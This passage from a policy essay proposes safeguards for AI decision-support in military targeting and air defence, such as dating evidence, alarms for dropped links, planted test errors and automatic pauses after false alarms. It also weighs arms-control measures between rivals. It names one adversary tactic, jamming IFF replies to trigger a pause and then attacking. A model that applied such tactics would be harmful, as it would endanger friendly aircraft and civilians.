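The quickest safeguard is to show how old the evidence is. At Minab, a note that nobody had checked the building for seven years would have taken about a second to read. The date would have to be when someone last examined the site, not when someone last saved the file. Software could also be barred from nominating a building without a recent image. That would delay some strikes, but most buildings could still be struck a day later.

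An aircraft's reported position goes out of date quickly. At 250 metres per second, an airliner covers 15 kilometres in a minute. If a data link delays reports by a minute, the display should show a circle with a 15-kilometre radius around the last known position, instead of a single point that looks exact.

A confidence score is harder to use than a short explanation, because the score may be accurate only in conditions like those in which the system was tested. A note such as "no IFF reply; IFF faulty since 18:00" takes little longer to read than "94 percent hostile" and shows the crew what to check. Tatasciore and Loft's experiment gives some support for such explanations, even under a deadline.

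Each sensor and link can send a short signal every few seconds, and a computer on the ship can raise an alarm when the signals stop. This works even when the ship is cut off. But a crew that hears the alarm eleven times a day may reset the equipment and carry on, as Gettysburg's did. The software should also stop treating a missing IFF reply as evidence of hostility while the fault lasts, which takes no time from the crew. The accidents are strong evidence that crews need such help, but they don't show whether this remedy would work.

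When a track's identity is in doubt, software can require a second sensor or a radio call before it recommends firing. A 20-second call would fit into the 55 seconds the crew had for the slower missile in the earlier example, but not into the less than 2 seconds they had for the faster one. A jet coming in to land at 300 knots, like the one Gettysburg shot down, would leave about 130 seconds at the same distances, so friendly aircraft that look suspicious are often slow enough to check. But the crew could make only six such calls in a row in 130 seconds, and an attacker could use up that time with slow drones.

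Commanders can also set limits in advance, which need neither a link nor a decision during the attack. They might tell the software to recommend targets only inside a certain area and only until 6 a.m., and never to recommend anything on a protected list. The list could include radars that also serve nuclear forces, if the staff know which ones do. Permitted target types have to be defined narrowly. Under the directive, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a group, but not every aircraft of a given model. This makes sense because both sides may fly the same model, as Russia and Ukraine do.

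It is hard to decide what should happen if the time limit expires while the link needed to renew it is down. For strikes, stopping is usually the safer default. For missile defence, stopping could leave the people the system protects exposed to deadly attack, so a commander might let the authority to engage ballistic missiles continue and let the rest lapse. The directive's general instruction to stop or ask the operator doesn't solve this problem, because the system can't ask without a link and stopping can be deadly.

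Testing with jammed links and false data takes months, but it happens before a war and so causes no delay during one. The directive requires realistic testing for weapons, including proof that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour, and advisory software needs the same testing. DASH 2 is good evidence that tests find ordinary faults, since it exposed the failure to allow for cloud within two weeks. There is much less evidence that tests find faults an enemy has discovered and is waiting to exploit on the first day of a war, which was Parnas's objection.

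Practising with the software switched off should help crews keep the habit of forming their own picture of the battle, but it won't restore their speed. If twenty people using Maven do the work of 2,000, the same twenty without it might handle about 1 percent as many targets, so they would need to practise choosing the ten most important out of 1,000.

Planted errors are another way to keep people alert. Airport security systems similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. With the very accurate software in the earlier example, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each item can go nearly three hours without a real error to find. If one in every 50 items were a planted error, the reviewer would have one to find about every eight minutes. Checking the planted items would take up about 2 percent of the reviewer's time. In a live system, they would be dangerous unless engineers could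 guarantee that nobody could fire at a planted track. The West Point results give some reason to think that training helps, but they don't come from a test of this method.

Pausing the software after too many false alarms could limit the damage from a fault that everyone has missed. In the earlier example, the software wrongly labels two friendly flights hostile on an average day. If the errors are independent, chance alone would trigger a pause set at the eighth false label in a day about once every two and a half years, and one set at the fifth about every 19 days. On the afternoon when an IFF fault mislabels 50 flights, the higher threshold would stop the software after eight. A crew that catches 90 percent of the errors would then fire at about one friendly aircraft instead of five.

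That calculation assumes that the crew learns of each mistake immediately, perhaps because the pilot answers the radio. But Gettysburg fired its two missiles about 40 seconds apart, before anyone had recognised the first mistake. An enemy could also jam IFF replies to trigger the pause and then attack, a risk that stock exchanges do not face when they halt trading. The pause should therefore stop only recommendations to fire at slow, unidentified tracks, and leave the defence against ballistic missiles running.

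### Measures between rivals

Separating conventional from nuclear command systems would protect both sides without requiring anyone to make a decision during the battle. A strike on a conventional radar would no longer disrupt the watch for nuclear missiles, and a false track would have no direct route into the nuclear warning computers. But separation means paying for two sets of equipment, and it reassures an enemy only if the enemy knows which is which, which would also reveal where the nuclear command posts are. The United States is moving the other way. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, connecting nuclear command to JADC2 is one of that strategy's five lines of effort.

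Klare would start with unofficial meetings between experts, then move to official talks, steps that each country takes alone, and finally binding agreements. His priorities for those agreements include a ban on attacking another country's nuclear command systems with missiles or cyberattacks. He also wants strict limits on automated decision-support systems that inform or start major battlefield decisions, with people in ultimate control. As a step a country could take alone, he cites a proposal by the nuclear policy scholar James Acton for internal barriers against launching cyberattacks on nuclear command systems hastily or by mistake.

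Hotlines work too slowly to stop a missile already in flight, but they can help afterwards. If a US cruiser shot down a Chinese patrol aircraft by mistake, a call within ten minutes might reach Beijing before its leaders had chosen a response. A hotline needs a working connection and someone with authority at each end, so attacks on command posts could disable it when leaders most needed it.

CNAS proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would set rules for how these systems behave near each other and provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas and perhaps a hotline. This idea has the best record, though the evidence comes from human crews. Many people credit the 1972 agreement with reducing the risk of accidental escalation. The United States and China signed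 similar agreements in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters continued. Agreements between India and China in 1996 and 2005 did not prevent fighting on their border in 2020, but both sides mostly avoided firearms, as they had agreed, and this probably saved lives.

CNAS also suggests keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones or airliner flight paths. It acknowledges that countries will be least willing to accept such limits in disputed territory, because staying out might weaken their claims. Keeping AI advice out of an area would be harder still, because a patrol that can spot an uncrewed boat can't tell whether an officer on a crewed one is following a program's recommendation.

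This is part of a larger objection that nobody can count or inspect software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* gives an example from missile inspections. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can establish what an AI model will do in a war. Even if inspectors could examine a model, its owner could replace it the next day.

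The objection is much weaker against rules about visible behaviour. The two fleets in the earlier example, whose software kept recommending defensive steps, could agree not to switch on missile-guidance radars within a certain distance of each other. Each fleet could detect a violation with its own receivers, whatever software the other was using. Acton, quoted by Klare, makes a related argument about a promise not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command. Nobody could verify it in the traditional way, but each country could detect an intrusion and retaliate. This safeguard is less reassuring, because some intrusions go unnoticed for months and retaliation may itself escalate the conflict.

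Restraint may also favour the side that cheats. Suppose two rivals agree that their staffs will wait an extra five minutes before approving any strike. Each staff normally needs five minutes to approve a strike on a mobile launcher, which drives away ten minutes after firing. The side that keeps the agreement approves its strike just as the launcher leaves, while the side that cheats has five minutes left to hit it. Neither can see whether the other waited. CNAS notes that countries tried to apply the old rules on attacking merchant ships to submarines, which had to surface and expose themselves to comply. In the First World War, the advantage of breaking the rules was too great.

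A promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches has less of this problem. CNAS expects most countries to sign only if they already intend to act that way, so they would lose little if a rival cheated. For the same reason, the promise might not change much. The countries most tempted by automatic retaliation are those that fear a first strike could kill their leaders. CNAS warns that if such a country gave up an automatic system, it might become more likely to launch early on a false alarm.
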